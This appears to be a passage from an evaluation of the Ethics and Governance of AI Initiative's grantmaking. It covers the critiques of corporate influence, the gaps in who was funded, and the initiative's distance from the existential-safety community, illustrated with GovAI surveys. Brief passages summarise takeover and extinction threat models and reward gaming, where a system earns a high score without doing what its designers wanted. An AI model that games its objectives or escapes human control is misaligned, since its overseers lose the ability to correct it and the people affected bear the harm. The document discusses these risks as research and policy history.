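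These examples show that the initiative did not work only for mild or voluntary rules, as the strongest version of the charge holds. They do not disprove Ochigame's claim about where most of the money in the field went. The ACLU and EFF grants add up to $735,000, about 3 percent of what the initiative awarded. Companies could readily accept much of its other work, including Amazon's bias test and the study of AI principles. Ochigame goes too far in calling AI ethics a field "conjured by a corporate lobby," since academics had been holding workshops on fairness before the initiative existed. The essay's own history is more careful, tracing research on algorithmic fairness to a 2012 paper by Microsoft scientists, whose lead author recalled that managers encouraged the work because it might spare a new advertising system trouble with regulators.

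### Replies and later debate

None of the initiative's leaders seems to have answered the essay in print, and Ito did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Some of the published responses were sympathetic. DataEthics' *Follow the Money* suggested changing the headline from "manipulates" to "buys" academia. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues reprinted the full essay in *Economies of Virtue*.

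The most relevant counterargument came slightly earlier, in Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Bietti agreed that companies increasingly used the language of ethics to avoid regulation, a practice critics call "ethics washing," but thought that some critics had gone on to dismiss ethics itself as a public relations exercise, a rival to political organizing, or ivory-tower talk. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing" and argues that moral philosophy is a way of comparing policies and does not favor self-regulation over law.

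Bietti's draft is dated December 1, 2019, nearly three weeks before Ochigame's essay, so it responds to the wider criticism rather than the essay itself. It applies to the essay only in part. Ochigame mostly uses "ethical AI" as the name of a corporate program, but also demands legal restrictions on surveillance and military technology for plainly moral reasons. Bietti could accept that argument as ethics. They disagree about whether the word "ethics" is worth defending. Bietti defended it at FAT* 2020, the conference that Ochigame cites as an example of corporate influence.

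FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* has since defended outside money as a way to keep attendance affordable, but admitted that it raises "serious concerns" about the conference's independence and the legitimacy it may give sponsors. In the wider debate, *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) warns that criticizing AI can become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values it reflects.

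### Who was left out

The evaluators also had criticisms, mainly about who got the money. Academic institutions received 80 percent of it, and more than three-quarters of that share went to the two anchor institutions, so this was mostly a result of the initiative's original design. Advocacy groups received 5 percent, yet they won most of the changes in law that the evaluation describes. Academic research may take longer to have an effect, and some of the advocates relied on it. Still, the initiative was meant "to directly impact both policy and technologies," as the two centers put it, and it could have given more to the organizations that were doing so.

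Etulain and colleagues also report that only six grantees, or 15 percent, were outside the United States, with two each in South America, Britain and Asia. They seem to have missed at least one, the University of Regina in Canada. The six they apparently mean received only about $1.2 million, or 5 percent of the total. This fit poorly with the initiative's international ambitions, and the habit of finding grantees through personal contacts probably contributed to it.

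The two centers had also promised to create a "common roof" for the field. Individual grantees held large, popular events, but nobody brought the grantees together as a group. The evaluators suggest that even a newsletter or an annual gathering would have helped. Their interviewees disagreed about whether the initiative had created a community at all. The evaluators cite a ranking of published AI research from 2015 to 2019, which placed Harvard first and MIT third, as evidence that the two centers led the field. But that ranking covers AI research of every kind, and about two of its five years came before the initiative began.

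## How separate it was from the existential-safety community

The initiative also gave little money to the researchers, funders and advocates in the existential-safety community, who worry mainly that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Its leaders had chosen other problems and said so from the start. But the separation was not complete, because one of the initiative's grants paid for surveys that a leading funder of existential-safety work was also supporting at the time.

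### Why its leaders chose near-term problems

In February 2017, a month after the fund's launch, Urs Gasser, then Berkman Klein's executive director, described the center in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* as "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI.'" The newspaper explained "Big AI" as humanlike systems of the kind seen in films. Gasser was more concerned about technologies that affected "people's lives right now." He asked whether judges and banks were using algorithms that treated minorities unfairly, and whether AI on social media was promoting fake news in ways that changed democracy.

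The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative made the same choice on its website, which listed three "near-term" areas of work: justice, the quality of public information, and "autonomy and interaction," which included how people judge the behavior of self-driving cars. Its leaders believed these were among the areas where AI was having the most impact. They introduced the list with "at present," so they may have expected their priorities to change.

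Recent events had made these problems hard to ignore. Etulain and colleagues recall that in 2016, while the backers were planning the fund, the news site ProPublica reported racial bias in software used in criminal justice, a car driving on autopilot was involved in a fatal crash for the first time, and misinformation spread during the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. Jonathan Zittrain told the evaluators he worried that advances in AI would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs," which increasingly meant large companies. This was another reason to fund independent research, whether or not anyone ever built a humanlike system.

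Gasser, who did not dismiss the longer-term risks, was describing the priorities of a center full of lawyers and social scientists. They probably had more to offer on bail decisions than on controlling hypothetical machines.

### The case for working on extinction first

The existential-safety community had its own reasons for urgency. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, so researchers had to learn how to align it with human values before anyone built it. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods, and that it would kill everyone.

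On this view, the most important question about a mistake is whether it can be corrected. A court can stop using a biased risk score, though that does not undo the harm to people it has already jailed, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused extinction. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, made preventing extinction a moral priority by counting the interests of future generations. The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had turned some of the worries into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

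Critics answer that this focus takes money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalized groups, who are in effect told to wait. Some engineers, in turn, complain that AI ethics' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller describe both arguments without choosing between them.

Whether the initiative chose well depends largely on how likely advanced AI is and how soon it might come. Spending heavily on a remote possibility does look like a distraction, but waiting is reckless if advanced AI may arrive within a decade or two. This was harder to judge in 2017 than it is now. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that expected AI to transform the world in the coming decades, concedes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its founding premise was "speculative at the time."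 The initiative's choice was therefore reasonable when its leaders made it, but would be harder to defend today if it meant ignoring advanced AI altogether.

### The surveys that both sides paid for

The initiative gave GovAI $250,000, about 1 percent of the money it awarded. GovAI was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford. The award supported surveys of AI researchers and the public, and GovAI's questions covered the concerns of both communities.

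In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) credits the initiative's fund and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and works closely with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Each person answered questions about five problems chosen at random from a list of 13. The list included bias in hiring and criminal justice, which the initiative was already working on. It also included "value alignment," or keeping AI's decisions in line with human values, and failures of critical AI systems that could kill at least a tenth of humanity.

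On average, respondents rated every problem between "somewhat" and "very" important. Privacy, surveillance, cyberattacks and online manipulation ranked highest when Zhang and Dafoe combined importance with likelihood. Respondents rated catastrophic failures less important than value alignment, whose description mentioned only harm to individual users. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people gave catastrophic failures a lower rating because they thought them unlikely.

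The same respondents were still fairly gloomy about advanced AI. The Center for the Governance of AI reported that 34 percent thought machines that could outperform typical people at almost all economically relevant tasks would be bad for humanity, including 12 percent who expected the result to be "extremely bad," possibly meaning extinction. Only 26 percent expected it to be good. The median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

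It is not clear how much of this survey the initiative paid for. GovAI's report describes the fund's grant as support for later surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere. Etulain and colleagues wrote in 2022 that GovAI had not yet published a public survey the initiative had funded. They probably meant one of those later surveys, because the American results had come out years earlier.

In the fall of 2019, GovAI and its partners contacted 3,030 people who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 68 percent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 47 percent in 2016. But the team had changed the definition of safety. The 2016 questionnaire gave research on long-term existential risks as an example of safety work,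 while the 2019 one described safety as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at following its operator's intentions, which someone could support without worrying about extinction.

The five problems the researchers considered most important also came from both agendas: bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy, and mass surveillance. Fifty-nine percent of the researchers agreed that institutions should review the possible harms of research before publishing it.

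*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used forecasts from 296 of the researchers. Together, they gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, decades later than the public's guess for a similarly defined technology. The median researcher gave a 20 percent chance that its long-run effects would be "extremely good" and a 2 percent chance that they would be "extremely bad", such as extinction. Both communities could use the 2 percent figure, because it is small to someone deciding whether to work on bail algorithms this year but very large to someone concerned with human extinction.

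Both papers acknowledge support from the initiative's fund, from Open Philanthropy and from the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department program for social science. The forecasting paper also acknowledges the Long-Term Future Fund, which grew out of effective altruism. So funders with quite different worries paid for the same project. The people also knew one another. Zhang and Dafoe thank both Tim Hwang, the initiative's director, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for feedback. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another of the initiative's grantees, had helped publish a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

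The initiative also gave Cambridge $252,291 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre's founding director, Huw Price, had co-founded the existential risk centre, but the grant funded more immediate work. According to Etulain and colleagues, it paid for workshops on what European data protection law required of algorithms' interpretability, meaning how well people can understand how a system reaches its results, and for technical research on making AI's internal representations easier to interpret. This is weaker evidence of overlap than the GovAI grant, since lawyers and fairness researchers wanted explanations of automated decisions for their own reasons. Together, the two grants made up about 2 percent of the initiative's awards.

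### Who kept paying

GovAI has done well since. It is now independent of Oxford, and it reports that people from its training programs went on in 2025 to places including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. It plans to add staff in Washington. Allan Dafoe, who worked on all three survey papers, had joined DeepMind by the time the last one appeared.

The initiative deserves little credit for this growth, because other funders gave far more. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) lists four grants to GovAI from November 2024 and February 2025 alone. They total $4,436,820, nearly 18 times the initiative's single award and almost a fifth of everything the initiative gave. About $4 million of this was general support, not tied to particular projects.

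The difference in how long the funding lasted may have mattered more than the difference in ideas. Nobody replenished the initiative's fund, so its grantees had to look elsewhere for money just as their projects were becoming established. GovAI had a funder that kept supporting it. A group that relies heavily on one donor is vulnerable if the donor's priorities change, but steady funding allows people to plan a career in the field.

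At least one of the initiative's original backers, Omidyar Network, returned to the subject and is part of Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that fund work on AI. But the coalition is new and came too late to help grantees whose money from the initiative had run out by 2022.

### How far apart the two fields are

Two recent studies have tried to measure how separate AI ethics is from AI safety, a field that includes the existential-safety community but also people working on more ordinary failures. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, and report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

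Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results make the safety and ethics fields look less separate. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 percent had terms from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people hold the network together, since the best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the labels at random, so it mostly reflects how co-authorship works in general. Their better evidence is that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, which is a real but not huge gap.

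In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyzed the content of 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 59 papers did what they call "critical bridging," facing the disagreements while working on a shared problem. Another 32, mostly ethics papers, rejected the other field's framing outright.

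"Disengaged" is a harsh label for some of these papers. It included papers that cited the other field only in passing, and a paper on fairer credit scores has no particular need to discuss human extinction. The scoring was also somewhat subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model's labels was only modest at first and improved after they read its explanations. They also found plenty of common ground between the fields, including interpretability, data transparency and weak governance. Many researchers seem to be working on related problems without reading each other's work.

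Neither study can show whether the initiative widened or narrowed the gap, because neither sorts papers by funder. Roytburg and Miller's data also begin in 2020, after the last new awards. Their sample leaves out journals, so it misses the 2021 survey paper, one of the initiative's best examples of work that spans the two fields. The initiative has one indirect connection to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results, because it helped to start FAccT, the conference that supplied more than half of the ethics papers in their sample (942 of 1,775). But the fields might have been just as far apart without that conference.

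### What Berkman Klein now does about advanced AI

The Berkman Klein Center, which was "less focused" on Big AI in 2017, now discusses it regularly. In May 2025 it hosted a talk on the national security problems that artificial general intelligence might cause. In February 2026 the law professor Gabriel Weil spoke there about using liability law to make AI companies bear the cost of catastrophic risks they create. A March talk by Tyler Whitmer on suing AI companies ranged from suicides linked to chatbots to autonomous agents. In April the center hosted Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI, to discuss a technology that "might reshape the world within the decade."

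This is a clear change in the center's interests, but much weaker evidence that the two communities are converging, because a center can invite speakers without agreeing or working with them. The center has also hosted people who doubt the more dramatic forecasts. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan argued for seeing AI as "normal technology," against both utopian and dystopian visions. AI has also changed since 2017, and a center that studies it would probably have taken up advanced systems even without contact with the existential-safety community.

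A November 2025 event, "AI Triad: A Dialogue Across Differences," came closer to bringing the camps together. The center described AI as a "battleground of competing values, incentives, and worldviews" and set out to have people with rival outlooks respond to one another, including accelerationists, who want faster progress. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend this kind of structured disagreement, among other methods, though a single event is a modest start.

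The center's interpretability work goes further by combining the two fields' approaches in one product, a dashboard meant to show ordinary users what a chatbot infers about them as they talk to it. The dashboard relies on looking inside a language model, which is mostly done by safety researchers, to tell people how a system is judging them, which is an old demand of AI ethics.
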